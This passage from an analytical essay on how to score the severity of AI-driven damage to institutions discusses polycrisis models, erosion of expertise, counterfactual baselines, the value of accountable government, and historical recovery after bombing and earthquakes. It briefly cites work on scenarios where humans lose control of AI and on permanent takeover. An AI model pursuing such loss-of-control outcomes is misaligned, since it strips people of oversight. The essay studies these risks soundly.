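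The shock in this scenario is too large to show whether the earlier erosion mattered. In theory, a modest disturbance should be enough after such erosion, but blackouts affecting billions of people would be a catastrophe for any society, however healthy. Isolating the effect of the erosion would require a comparison with the same attack on a society that hadn't suffered it. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still need to model these feedbacks and check the models against historical data. She treats the complexity of her account as an advantage because it directs attention to early warning signs, but this is less persuasive while no one knows which signs to watch.

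She also answers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without wiping out humanity. She argues that today's world is far more interconnected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly trouble in one region can reach all the others. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble spreads but weaker evidence that it leads to collapse, since courts, parliaments and payment systems in most countries struggled and then resumed normal work.

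Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh includes only harmful feedback. This objection fits Kasirzadeh's story better than her theory, since her diagram of rising fragility allows for partial recoveries. In the story, citizens resist surveillance, but governments respond with more of it.

Bales works out a related model, a "polycrisis", in three claims. AI will cause several distinct harms. Together they will do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. And the result will be, or will lead to, an existential catastrophe. One can write the middle claim as:

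combined harm = sum of the separate harms + harm from interaction

Suppose that a cyberattack alone would stop pension payments in a city for three weeks, and a wave of forged official notices alone would delay them by one. Together they stop payments for ten weeks, because pensioners can't tell which request to re-register is genuine. The separate harms account for four of those weeks and their interaction adds six. A scorer who enters ten weeks under cyberattack and another ten under disinformation has counted the same missing pensions twice, a danger that Bales mentions. He also points out that one could divide disinformation into Monday's and Tuesday's, so the number of harms on a list doesn't indicate severity.

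The harms need not involve malice. Bales describes two ways AI could make accidents worse. A company may use an AI system because it is cheaper than staff, even though it makes more mistakes. Or the system may make fewer mistakes but connect so many services that one failure brings them all down. The second is harder for a pension agency to anticipate, because its error rate could fall every year until a single failure stops all payments.

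Bales claims only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to investigate, and compares his method to NASA's study of how a space mission might fail. He assumes that no single actor will dominate the world, that change will stay slow enough for people to engage with it, and that no AI agent will pursue its goals without limit. He deliberately leaves out benefits, including the chance that AI will help defenders of computer networks more than attackers. This is reasonable in a search for dangers, but a scorer can't treat the harms he describes as net damage.

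There is evidence for some of the separate harms, but very little for their interaction. Bales reported in February 2025 that AI-written disinformation was already about as persuasive as human writing, but that disinformation campaigns had plausibly had little impact on election results. He warns readers to treat this as a snapshot. Kasirzadeh points to phone hacking against opposition politicians in Greece and the use of Pegasus spyware against civil society in Poland. Both cases predate 2025, and this kind of spyware needs little or no AI, but they show that elected governments will spy on their opponents when they have the means. In 2023, Polish voters removed the government responsible, which is the kind of correction that Jedlička finds missing.

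### Damage from ordinary use

Hartzog and Silbey, two law professors at Boston University, argue that AI damages institutions when people use it as its designers intended, even without a plot or a final shock. They call current systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". They define an institution as the shared norms and values of a field such as medicine or education, rather than its hospitals and schools. A scorer who adopts their definition has to measure habits and beliefs, which is harder than counting events such as late payments.

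AI first erodes an institution's expertise. A pension clerk who retires normally teaches her successor what the manual leaves out, such as which employers report the wrong dates. If AI has taken over the files, she has no successor to teach, and colleagues who only check its output get less practice. Decisions then get worse. In an ordinary office, a case passes through several people who can question it, and a junior who thinks a rule is cruel can take it to a superior. Automation removes these chances to object and, in Hartzog and Silbey's view, hands moral choices to the software's developers. People also spend more of the day dealing with machines instead of colleagues, so they lose the shared purpose and tolerance of disagreement that institutions depend on.

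Hartzog and Silbey cite a 2025 survey by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues as evidence for the loss of skill. In the survey, office workers and professionals reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used generative AI. Self-reported effort is weak evidence of lost skill and even weaker evidence that an institution is failing.

The argument that AI could damage institutions' decisions is stronger. Years before ChatGPT, the Dutch tax authority used a system that wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud and left them without recourse. Officials made the harm much worse by demanding that parents repay entire benefits over small errors. The tax authority did grave harm for years before other institutions stopped it. Journalists and members of parliament exposed the affair, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021.

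The argument is weakest where it moves from AI wearing institutions down to AI destroying them. Hartzog and Silbey say that staff lose skill when AI is right and lose time on corrections when it is wrong, so the institution suffers either way. No observation could count against such an argument. It also leaves little room for institutions to adapt, although one of their footnotes contains an example. When commercial legal databases offered law schools discounts in return for training students on their platforms, universities in several countries built free public databases in response.

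Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, complains in the abstract of his reply to Hartzog and Silbey that they seem to compare institutions that use AI with institutions as they ought to be. Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* reprints the abstract. Perlman is hardly neutral, since his law school promotes AI enthusiastically and he drafted the reply with the help of an AI model, but his objection is a good one. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer has to choose between imperfect AI advice and no advice, so comparing the AI with a competent lawyer doesn't help her much.

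Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both pieces for Jotwell in April 2026, has more sympathy for the warning but doubts that AI started the trouble. He recalls that in 2020 reporters at the New York Times protested against the opinion editor, James Bennet, and the publisher gave in. Horwitz thinks respect for roles and hierarchy had already disappeared by then, and describes AI as "an accelerant, poured over a house that's already on fire". Others may judge that dispute differently, but it happened more than two years before ChatGPT appeared.

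### What a scenario must state before anyone can score it

"AI destroys the courts" cannot be scored for severity because it does not specify which courts, for how long, or compared with what. A scenario must define seven points before it can be scored. The table defines them for the minister's takeover, with some details added to the story.

| Point | Question | The minister's takeover |
|---|---|---|
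| Baseline | What would have happened otherwise? | An election on a complete register, with judges as independent as they were the year before |
| Dates | When does the event start and end? | From the first removal of a judge until outsiders can again check an election, or for ten years if that comes sooner |
| Place and population | Where, and how many people? | One country with 12 million adults |
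| Functions lost | What no longer works? | Independent courts and the power to vote a government out; pensions, policing and land records continue |
| Type of damage | Breakdown or capture? | Capture |
| Consequences | How far does the story go? | As far as the laws that the new parliament passes, leaving out later emigration or war |
| AI's causal share | What did AI add? | Without it he would have needed 300 loyal clerks and three years, and someone would probably have talked |

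Small differences in these entries can change a score considerably. A scorer who counts only people struck off the register finds 400,000 victims, while one who counts everyone who can no longer remove the government finds 12 million. Both counts are correct, but the first measures loss of the right to vote and the second measures loss of a fair election. The scenario therefore has to specify the function before it gives a number.

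A breakdown is easy to date, since it starts when payments stop and ends when they resume, but capture and gradual decline are much harder. For a slow process, the scorer may have to pick a marker, such as the first year in which most benefit decisions get no human review. The choice is partly arbitrary, but without a shared marker, two people scoring the same decline will measure different periods.

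Some scenarios change from one type of failure to another. In Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario, governments first use surveillance to escape control by their citizens, which is capture. After the blackouts, they can't keep order at all, which is breakdown. A single label would leave out one of these phases, so it is better to describe and date each separately.

### Baselines and blame

Perlman's question about comparisons matters most when choosing the baseline. Suppose a housing court, which would ideally hear every case within a month, uses AI to sort its cases. Last year tenants waited six months, and a shortage of judges would have raised the wait to nine months by next year even without AI. With AI it rises to eleven. The damage is ten months compared with the ideal, five compared with last year, and two compared with what would have happened without AI. Only the last comparison isolates the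 effect of AI. If the wait had risen to seven months instead, AI would have saved tenants two months, even though the court was slower than the year before.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without AI, and people with a stake in the score will argue about it, but a scorer can at least give a range. If the wait was eleven months and would have been eight to ten without AI, AI added one to three months.

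Political decline is a harder case, because AI may do more damage to a court that politicians have already weakened. In a hypothetical country, officials now obey 90% of court rulings against the government, and the next ten years could go in four ways.

| Over ten years | Rulings obeyed at the end | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Neither AI nor political decline | 90% | 0 |
| AI only | 85% | 5 |
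| Political decline only | 70% | 20 |
| Both | 55% | 35 |

Of the 35 points lost, 20 would have been lost to political decline even without AI. The proper baseline includes that decline, so AI accounts for 15 points, not all 35. By the same method, the political decline accounts for 30, because AI alone would have caused a loss of only 5. The two figures add up to 45, 10 more than the total loss, because both include the 10 points that are lost only when the two causes occur together.

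The right figure depends on the purpose. The severity of the AI event is 15 points, and the national total of 35 should be reported with it to show how bad things are. Someone who wants to divide responsibility can split the joint 10 points equally, which gives 10 to AI and 25 to politics. In his Jotwell review, Horwitz in effect asks Hartzog and Silbey for the third row of the table, the damage that would have occurred without AI.

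In the Dutch welfare affair, software helped pick out families for investigation, but officials decided to demand full repayment. If they had asked only for the money paid in error, many of those families would have faced a brief hardship instead of years of debt. A scorer who attributes all the harm to AI overlooks the officials' responsibility and will probably overestimate the harm that similar software would do under a milder repayment rule.

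AI may contribute to damage that no AI system carried out. If voters reject an honest vote count because they believe AI altered it, their belief causes the harm. Jedlička's argument suggests that such cases could become important, so a scorer should decide beforehand whether to count them as part of the AI event.

### Where the story stops

Many scenarios end too early to show damage to institutions. Suppose AI replaces 50,000 office workers in a city of a million. The workers lose $3 billion a year in wages, and their former employers gain $4 billion. A scorer who counts only these effects will report a net gain of $1 billion a year and no catastrophe.

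*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) takes a similar story further. In its path, capable AI comes into wide use, people lose their jobs, and they then can't afford what they need to survive. A scorer who follows this path will record poverty as well as layoffs. The paper places much of the remedy late in the path, in managing how AI enters society and making sure that people's needs are met.

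Even this version leaves out the effects on institutions. If the city depends on wage taxes, it may now have to close its courts two days a week and stop inspecting rented housing, which is a partial breakdown. The employers might then offer to fund the courts, and the judges would come to depend on the companies whose cases they hear. That would be the beginning of capture, but the courts would be open five days a week again, so a scorer who tracked only opening hours would record a full recovery.

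A scenario can also run too long, since almost any harm leads to war if one adds enough steps. Kasirzadeh's story ends in war, and by then deaths and wrecked cities would dominate any score, so it is little help in judging how bad the institutional damage was by itself. Each added step also makes the outcome less certain. If four steps each have a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has about a 24% chance of happening.

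A scorer can treat each stopping point as a separate scenario with its own severity score, rather than lower the score to allow for this doubt. The scenarios here are the layoffs alone, the layoffs with part-time courts, and the layoffs with courts that the employers pay for. Forecasters can then estimate how likely each one is.

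## Whether institutional damage should be counted separately

In the city where AI replaced 50,000 office workers, switching from part-time courts to employer-funded ones would barely change deaths or incomes in the first year. A scorer who thinks the switch matters would need either a separate dimension for institutional damage or a much longer forecast of how judges who depend on employers affect people's lives.

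Opponents of counting institutional damage separately say that it counts the same harm twice, invites political bias and treats the fall of a bad government as a loss. Supporters say that ordinary counts stop too early to include later harm, that institutions determine whether other harms get repaired, and that people have a right to accountable government whatever its effects.

### The double-counting objection

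The objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nothing matters in itself except how people's lives go: how long they live, their health, their income and their freedom.
2. Institutions matter only through their effects on those things.
3. The other dimensions already record all of these effects.
4. So a separate entry for institutions counts some harms twice.

Suppose a city's courts close for a year, and builders turn down $30 million of work because they can't make customers pay. If closed courts are bad only because of losses like this one, a scorer who enters the $30 million under economic loss and also scores the damage to the courts has counted the same harm twice.

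A recent scale shows how easily a scorer can count the same harm more than once. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, grades severity in ten columns. The top level includes "authoritarian lock-in" under democratic norms, the complete abolition of rights under human and civil rights, and a "total surveillance state" under privacy, so one lasting dictatorship could get the highest grade three times. Civil war appears as an example of a breakdown of truth and trust, though its deaths also belong under physical harm. Physical damage can be counted twice too. Property damage and financial loss have the same top-level range, $100 billion to over $10 trillion, and a careless scorer could enter the same wrecked power stations under both.

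Overlap between categories matters little in a harm profile if nobody adds up the columns. But readers tend to add them informally, so a catastrophe with three top grades looks worse than one with a single top grade, even if the three grades partly count the same harm.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the word "freedom" in the first one is ambiguous. If it includes living under rulers whom people can remove, the opponent is already counting accountable government, and the dispute is only about what to call that category. If it means only freedom from prison and censorship, people in a captured state that governs mildly may have lost none of it. The third premise is false for most real scores. The US state laws, for example, count casualties and property but not freedom in either sense.

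### What ordinary counts leave out

Some severity counts end long before the harm does. The organisers of the 2022 forecasting tournament counted only deaths within five years, and the state laws count only harm from a single incident. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) suggests that any judgement of a pandemic's scale should arguably include its educational, economic and cultural after-effects, which may take several years to play out.

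Stopping the count early can leave out most of the damage. Suppose losing the land register costs a city $200 million in the first year, while clerks work from paper, and $150 million a year for the next nineteen years, because banks won't lend against houses with doubtful titles. The total is $200 million after one year and $3.05 billion after twenty. A separate entry for the register would double-count the losses if the scorer has already forecast all twenty years, but if she stops after one year, that entry is the only sign of the other $2.85 billion.

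Even a count that covers a long period can measure the wrong thing. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, plots the severity and persistence of twelve scenarios in which people lose control of AI, using economic impact as a proxy for severity. Giving persistence its own axis is sensible, but economic impact is a poor proxy for the severity of a takeover like the interior minister's, which leaves the economy running.

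Institutions also affect future harms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* quotes the economist Amartya Sen's observation that no independent democracy with a fairly free press has ever had a substantial famine. His explanation is that politicians who face free elections and a free press have reason to respond when poor people say they are hungry. A country that loses its free press and its opposition during a run of good harvests therefore has no famine deaths to count, even though its people have lost a protection against famine.

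A severity score leaves out the probability of the event itself, but it can include later harms weighted by their probability. Suppose a harvest has a 5% chance of failing each year, and the loss of the press means a failure would kill 20,000 more people. The loss then causes an expected 1,000 additional deaths a year. A scorer can enter these under deaths if she trusts the estimate, or record the loss of the press itself if she doesn't.

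Sen's observation alone doesn't prove that elections and newspapers prevent famine, since democracies also tend to be richer. A comparison within one country is more direct. After African Americans regained the right to vote in the United States in 1965, they secured many more benefits from the state than before, though other civil rights laws changed in the same years. Institutions also help with repair, because a council that can sign contracts and raise taxes can rebuild bridges. Past recoveries can show how much this matters.

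Both arguments are practical ones about harms missing from the count. A utilitarian who thinks only welfare matters can accept them, and they no longer apply once the scorer has counted every death, illness and lost dollar for as long as the effects last. No one can do that for a captured court system over twenty years. A separate entry for institutional damage therefore stands in for the effects the scorer can't forecast, and she should remove it for any years and effects she later estimates directly.

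### Accountable government as a good in itself

The remaining argument for a separate entry doesn't depend on gaps in the forecast:

1. People have a claim to a say in how others rule them, apart from any effect on their health, income or safety.
2. Capture takes that say away.
3. A count of deaths, health and income doesn't include this loss.
4. So even a perfect forecast of deaths, health and income leaves out a real harm.

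To test it, suppose the minister governs exactly as the elected government would have. For fifty years, the laws, taxes, pensions and life expectancy are what they would have been without him. Has anything bad happened to the country's 12 million adults?

Several philosophers would count institutional damage separately. Thomas Christiano argues that people often misjudge their own and others' interests, and that they have a fundamental interest in being able to see that they count as equals. When they disagree about how to run a shared society, he argues, they can see this only if everyone has an equal say. Under the minister, even a fair law depends on one man's goodwill. Niko Kolodny argues that people with more power to use force have a higher social status than everyone else, because that power usually determines who gets the other powers. On his view, the 12 million adults are now the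 minister's inferiors, however well he treats them.

Some defenders of democracy appeal to liberty instead, and say that people should control the laws that shape their lives. But voters who lose an election live under laws they opposed, so the argument seems to require unanimity, which no large country can reach.

Other philosophers deny the first premise. Richard Arneson argues that only people's interests or rights can justify power over them, so a distribution of political power has to be judged by its results. Steven Wall argues that the non-instrumental values claimed for democracy don't justify it. Classical utilitarianism doesn't recognize such values. The political theorist Laura Valentini writes that contemporary liberals agree that only democratic arrangements can be just but disagree about why. She thinks the answer depends on circumstances, and that in current circumstances the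 reasons to support democracy are mainly intrinsic.

The thought experiment is less decisive than it looks, because nobody really believes a ruler is certain to behave well for fifty years. Unease about the minister may just be fear of what he will do later, and a complete forecast would include that risk. But Christiano's argument could persuade even someone who cares only about welfare. If people have an interest in seeing that they count as equals, their lives go worse when they can't see this, and a welfare count needs a line for that loss.

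Even a very small weight on accountable government can greatly change a score. If the takeover lasts ten years, the 12 million adults spend a total of 120 million person-years unable to remove their government. Suppose each of those years is as bad as losing a thousandth of a year of life, or about nine hours. The total loss is then 120,000 years of life. At forty years lost per death, that is equivalent to about 3,000 deaths, the same as the toll in the bombed city. Someone who rejects the first premise would enter zero. No measurement can show which view is right, so the scorer has to state which one she took and what weight she used.

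### Captured states that work well

A captured state can do well on functional measures, such as the share of pensions that arrive on time. An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine argues that some untried forms of autocracy would probably outperform democracy and that, on a strictly instrumental view, some of them should be tried. A scorer who takes that view and looks only at services might record the minister's takeover as an improvement.

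Plato thought that democracy rewards skill at winning over crowds and undermines the expertise that good government needs. Modern critics point to surveys showing that many voters know little about politics. The usual reply is that any test for choosing expert rulers would probably select people from similar backgrounds who share the same biases. Trying an autocracy also poses a practical problem, since the trial is useful only if someone can stop it when the results are bad.

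For this reason a scorer should assess control as well as services, by asking who could find out about an abuse and who could stop it. In the minister's country nobody outside his circle could do either. This matters even to someone who cares only about results, because next year's pensions depend on the minister's continued goodwill. The harm from capture may take years to arrive, so a count that covers a short period is especially likely to miss it.

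Capture can also be popular. The EA Forum's entry on dystopia, which it defines as a civilization without most of its value, describes the philosopher Toby Ord's division of dystopias into those that nobody living in them wants, those that only some want, and those that most want. The same question arises in a single country. Suppose 70% of the minister's citizens support him. An instrumentalist would lower the score only if his supporters were right about the results. Christiano would not lower it much, because under public equality a majority may not vote away everyone else's democratic rights. Some defenders of collective self-determination hold that a people may choose undemocratic institutions, and they would say that a free choice greatly reduces the harm. The scorer would need evidence from before the takeover, since the minister now controls the files and the vote count.

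### Catastrophes without mass death

Scholars of existential risk already count some political outcomes among the worst possible events. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, divides existential catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. Unrecoverable collapse, the extreme case of institutional breakdown, leaves a world without civilization. Unrecoverable dystopia, the extreme case of capture, leaves "civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". Dystopia is the clearer example of a catastrophe without mass death, because writers usually picture collapse as following a war or a plague that kills a great many people.

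*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) describes a totalitarian regime that controls the Earth for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and nobody survives. Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that the worst of the damage came when the regime took over and escape became impossible, whereas a scorer who counts deaths would date the catastrophe to the eruption.

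Greaves prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that permanently destroys a large fraction of humanity's expected value. Expected value is the average value of possible futures, weighted by probability. She measures the fraction against immediate, painless extinction, and suggests either 90% or 50% as a reasonable threshold. In one of her examples, a dictatorship takes over the world and has about a 1% chance of ever losing power.

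To illustrate the definition with invented numbers, suppose that humanity's future has a value of 100 without the takeover, 0 after extinction and 5 under permanent dictatorship, and that an overthrow would restore the value to 100.

| Chance that people overthrow the regime | Expected value after the takeover | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100 = 5.95 | 94.05 |
| 50% | 0.50 × 5 + 0.50 × 100 = 52.5 | 47.5 |

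If the regime has a 1% chance of being overthrown, the takeover is an existential catastrophe at either threshold. If the chance is 50%, the takeover falls just short of the lower threshold. The regime may be equally cruel from day to day in both cases, and the classification differs only because recovery is more likely in the second.

Greaves also considers a dictatorship whose permanence is known only to its inner circle. She thinks the catastrophe happens when the regime takes over, not when other people later discover that it is permanent. This supports dating the minister's capture from when he removed the first judge, rather than from the day a newspaper exposes him.

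These definitions don't settle whether accountable government matters in itself. In the non-extinction cases Greaves discusses, the loss is generally in welfare, because either far fewer people live or most people live badly for a very long time. She adds in a footnote that a large enough loss of some other kind of value could also count in principle. So a reader who cares only about welfare can accept that a dictatorship might be among the worst possible outcomes and still object to scoring institutional damage separately.

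They also apply to the whole of humanity, usually permanently. The minister controls one country, and his rule may end when he dies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates recoverable disruption from irreversible collapse, permanent disempowerment and extinction, and warns against treating serious harm as if it ended humanity's prospects. A scorer could make the same mistake by giving one country's lost election a grade meant for global harm.

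### Political bias

The objection about bias doesn't depend on what has value:

1. Nobody can grade damage to a government without a view of how governments ought to work.
2. Scorers disagree about this, and some of them have something to gain from the grade.
3. So grades for institutional damage will reflect the scorers' politics, and official scores should leave them out.

Cremer and Kemp (2024) make a related complaint in *Democratising Risk*, arguing that defining existential risk by lost value ties the whole field to one group's idea of value. They mainly criticise an approach that gives great weight to advanced technology and vast future populations. They say an early definition of this kind would classify both extinction in a nuclear war and a billion years of fair, sustainable life without major technological progress as existential catastrophes. They doubt that many people would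 agree. They recommend studying catastrophes separately from the question of which forms of society are good or bad.

A scorer can partly follow this advice by recording facts that people of any party could check, such as "the government ignored 19 of 20 court orders this year" rather than "the rule of law has collapsed". But the choice of facts still depends on the scorer's values. Greaves points out that people who replace evaluative terms with descriptive ones rely on their own beliefs about which cases matter. Someone who tracks court orders rather than burglaries has taken a view about what a government is for. Even so, a false count of court orders is much easier to expose than a biased grade.

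The first two premises are reasonable, but they give little reason to leave institutional damage out and a better reason to score it separately. If an official combines a disputed judgement about an election with deaths and repair costs, the dispute affects the whole score. Giving the judgement its own line lets a reader who distrusts the official ignore that line and still use the rest.

Cremer and Kemp also want wider public deliberation about risk, which could help scorers choose what to record or how much weight to give it. Such deliberation would not work well inside a captured country, where citizens on a panel might be afraid to criticise the government. Outside scorers would have to make more of these choices there, and they have their own biases.

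### When a corrupt government falls

Some governments do so much harm that people are better off when they fall. A scale that counts every fallen government as damage will therefore count some improvements as damage.

In an invented country of 10 million people, the ruling family sells court judgements and public contracts. If nothing intervened, the family would stay in power for another ten years. Each year, its police would kill 15 people and corruption would cost the economy $200 million. Then a bank's AI auditing system publishes the family's accounts. The police stop obeying orders, and the government falls within a week.

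The following year is hard. Riots and disorder cause 40 more deaths than the country would otherwise have had, and the economy loses an extra $600 million. The courts work at half their usual capacity, though the pension office and land registry stay open. At the end of the year an elected government takes over. It restores the courts to normal capacity and ends the killings and corruption. The event then has four quite different scores:

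| What the scorer counts | Result compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| Deaths and money in the first year | 40 more deaths and $600 million lost |
| Deaths and money over ten years | 95 fewer deaths and $1.2 billion gained |
| Functional loss in the courts | 5 million person-years, all in the first year |
| Ability to remove the government over ten years | Nothing lost in the first year, then 90 million person-years gained |

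The ten-year figures include nine years without the old regime, whose absence prevents 135 deaths and saves $1.8 billion. The last row is a gain because people could not vote the family out before. Cotton-Barratt and Ord similarly treat humanity's escape from a totalitarian regime as a gain in expected value that can balance the earlier loss.

The objection defeats any scale that counts a change of government as damage in itself, but not a separate dimension that compares each function with the baseline and allows for gains. It also helps to distinguish the family from the offices it controlled, because most of the benefit came from the family's fall, and the year would have been far worse if the pension office and land registry had fallen too.

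The ten-year gain doesn't cancel the harm of the first year for every purpose. Forty people died, and an emergency planner needs to prepare for courts that only partly work, even if the country ends up better off. A scorer should therefore report the disruption and the net result side by side. Nobody knew in the first week that an election would follow, so the scorer should also score a version in which rival militias divide the country instead.

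### What each position requires of a scorer

| Position | What the scorer should do | Result for the minister's takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Only welfare matters, and the forecast is complete | Make no separate entry, and put later harms under deaths, health, income and freedom | Whatever harm the forecast contains, possibly very little |
| Only welfare matters, but the forecast is incomplete | Use institutional damage as a stand-in for the missing effects, and remove it as the forecast improves | An entry for the courts and elections, covering the effects not yet forecast |
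| Accountable government matters in itself | Always make a separate entry, with a stated weight | 12 million adults without a way to remove the government for up to ten years |
| Grades for institutions are too political | Publish facts that others can check, and keep them out of any combined score | 400,000 voters struck off, judges removed, and no outside check on the count |
| Some institutions deserve to fall | Compare with the baseline, and record gains as well as losses | A loss, because the baseline included a fair election |

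Most of these instructions are compatible. A scorer can compare an outcome with the baseline, publish facts that others can check and still choose how much weight to give accountable government. The sharpest conflict is between someone who values accountable government in itself and someone who cares only about welfare and claims to have a complete forecast. To support that claim for a takeover like the minister's, the second person would need a believable estimate of what judges, tax collectors and police will do for years without any outside check.

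A scorer who is undecided can split the institutional entry into two labelled parts, one for effects on people's lives that she couldn't forecast and one for the loss of accountable government itself. A reader who thinks only welfare matters can then delete the second part, and a reader with a better forecast can replace the first.

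## How recovery differs after physical destruction and after institutional collapse

The harm from losing a land register or a court system depends heavily on how long recovery takes. Bombed cities under working governments have usually recovered within about two decades, which is decent evidence that countries can replace buildings fairly quickly. The evidence for the common assumption that institutions take longer is weaker, partly because institutions tend to fail in countries that were already in trouble, and those earlier troubles may also slow recovery.

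### Bombed countries with working governments

In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), John Stuart Mill noted how quickly countries recover from earthquakes, floods and wars. Hirshleifer quotes him in *Disaster and Recovery* and adds that Germany and Japan were considerable economic powers again within ten years of their defeat in 1945. Mill argued that people wear out and replace most of their wealth every few years anyway, so an invader who burns it only brings the replacement forward, as long as the population survives with its skills and has enough to eat.

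The economist Jack Hirshleifer tested this idea against history in "Disaster and Recovery: A Historical Survey" (1963), which he wrote for RAND, a research organisation that advised the US military on nuclear war. He also concluded that collapses from inside a society may involve no visible destruction of resources, and that threats to property and the disruption of money caused the ones he studied (reprinted by the economics blogger DBx in *Quotation of the Day*, 2021).

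Russia between 1918 and 1921 fits this description. The Bolshevik government seized grain, banned most private trade and printed money until it was nearly worthless, and Petrograd lost more than half its population. Production revived after the government allowed private trade again in 1921. But Russia also had a civil war and a blockade in those years, so nobody can tell how much of the collapse the policies caused. Hirshleifer's method has the same weakness throughout, because he described a few striking cases without a comparison group.

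Davis and Weinstein, in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, brought statistics to the question in 2002. American bombers had attacked 66 Japanese cities and destroyed almost half the buildings in them. Davis and Weinstein took 114 cities, some bombed and some spared, and asked whether those that shrank most during the war grew most after it:

growth after the war = constant + b × growth during the war

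A city that lost a fifth of its people never makes up the loss if b is 0, and makes up all of it if b is −1. The researchers used deaths and destroyed buildings to isolate how much bombing had shrunk each city, and estimated that b was close to −1 for 1947–1960. By their account, most cities returned to their old relative size in about 15 years, while Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* puts the recovery at about two decades.

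The test compares Japanese cities only with one another, so b would be the same if the war had made every city equally poor. Population is also a poor guide to who came back or how they lived. A city can regain its population while its worst-hit streets stay poor, which is one reason to study damage within a city, as Harada, Ito and Smith's *Destruction from Above* does for Tokyo.

Germany offers a rough test of whether government affects recovery, because Allied bombers hit cities on both sides of what became the border. Broadstreet reports that Brakman, Garretsen and Schramm found in 2004 that population recovered in West German cities much as it had in Japan, but that East German cities followed a different course. Central planning may explain the difference, but East Germany also lost factories to Soviet reparations and millions of people to the West, so the comparison can't isolate the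 effect of planning.

### Vietnam and Laos

Japan and Germany were industrial countries before the war. A very poor country might not recover by itself, because its people may have nothing left over to invest. Miguel and Roland (2011), in *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam*, set out the condition for such a poverty trap. A district stops accumulating capital if

A·k^α ≤ c + (n + δ)·k

Here k is capital per worker, and A·k^α is what each worker produces with it. On the right, c is the least a person can live on, n is population growth and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. A district meets this condition when its output is at most enough to feed people and maintain the existing equipment. Bombs that destroy enough capital can push a district into the trap. The district can escape if workers and money can move between districts, or if a government moves capital in from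 elsewhere.

Vietnam seemed a likely place to find lasting economic damage from bombing, because American forces dropped at least three times the weight of bombs there that they had dropped in the whole of the Second World War. Nearly 70% of the bombs, missiles and rockets fell on a tenth of the 584 districts in Miguel and Roland's study. Pilots did not choose targets at random, so Miguel and Roland couldn't just compare bombed with unbombed districts. Instead, they used a district's distance from the 17th parallel, the border between North and South Vietnam, as an instrument, counting only the differences in bombing that this distance predicts. Negotiators in Geneva had drawn the border in 1954 for reasons that had little to do with local prosperity.

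In 1999, the poverty rate in a district with average bombing was an estimated 0.8 percentage points higher than it would have been with none, with a margin of error from 1.9 points lower to 3.5 points higher. This was a small difference compared with the national poverty rate of 41%. Heavily bombed provinces seem to have been somewhat poorer in 1992–93, though the difference was not statistically significant. Over the next decade, consumption grew about ten percentage points more in a province with average bombing than in one with none.

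The state's response is probably part of the reason. Between 1981 and 1985 the more heavily bombed half of the provinces received on average 31% more state investment per person than the other half, and 50% more in 1985 alone. The evidence therefore concerns recovery from destruction under a government strong enough to move money and labour, and Miguel and Roland warn against applying it to countries without one.

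Comparing bombed districts with spared ones can't show what the war did to Vietnam as a whole. If spared districts paid to rebuild bombed ones, the gap between them would close even if the war left both poorer than they would otherwise have been. Average income in 2005 was $3,256 in Vietnam and $8,666 in Thailand, which suggests a large national loss, though the two countries differed in many ways besides the bombing. High poverty rates in Quang Tri, the most heavily bombed province, hint that the effects of extreme destruction may last longer.

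The published numbers were also calculated with every district placed about two degrees of latitude, or some 220 kilometres, too far north, as Miguel and Roland (2023) explain in *Corrigendum to "The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam"*. This is a serious error in a study that relies on latitude, but the corrected distances track the old ones closely, and Miguel and Roland report only modest changes in the results. The figures above are therefore good approximations.

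Physical destruction can keep an area poor for decades. *Apocalypse Laos* (Riaño and Valencia, 2021) found that the parts of Laos that the United States bombed heavily between 1964 and the early 1970s were still poorer almost half a century later. Unexploded bombs explain much of this, because farmers can't safely plough fields that contain them, and clearance is slow and expensive. Laos also had a much weaker state than Vietnam, which may have helped keep its bombed areas poor.

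### Two earthquakes in Italy

Two similar earthquakes in Italy allow a closer comparison, because they struck areas with the same national government but different local institutions. The first killed almost 1,000 people in Friuli, in the north-east, in 1976. The second killed nearly 3,000 around Irpinia, in the south, in 1980. The state sent large sums to both areas. Local government in the north-east had a reputation for competence, while the south had more corruption and less trust in public bodies.

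Barone and Mocetti (2014), in *Natural disasters, growth and institutions*, needed to know how each region would have fared without its earthquake. They used the synthetic control method, which builds a stand-in for the damaged region out of undamaged ones:

1. Collect income per person for the damaged region and for many undamaged regions, over the years before the disaster.
2. Find the weighted average of undamaged regions that best matches the damaged one in those years. The weights add up to 100%.
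3. Follow the same weighted average after the disaster and treat the difference as the effect.
4. Repeat the exercise for regions that had no disaster. If they show equally large differences, the result may be chance.

In an invented example, a mix of 60% region A and 40% region B matches the damaged region's income for a decade before the earthquake. Twenty years after it, income is 150 in A and 125 in B, so the damaged region's estimated income without the earthquake is 0.6 × 150 + 0.4 × 125 = 140. If its actual income is only 126, the estimated loss is 10%.

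Barone and Mocetti found that the earthquakes in Friuli and Irpinia had almost no effect on income per person in the first few years, although income would have fallen without aid. After twenty years, income per person was about 23% higher in Friuli, and about 12% lower in Irpinia, than their estimate of what it would have been without the earthquake. Most of the difference came from productivity, meaning how much each region produced from a given amount of labour and equipment. They argue that rebuilding can make an economy more efficient, but that large amounts of aid can also increase corruption, distort markets and weaken civic trust, and that these harms are more likely where institutions were already poor.

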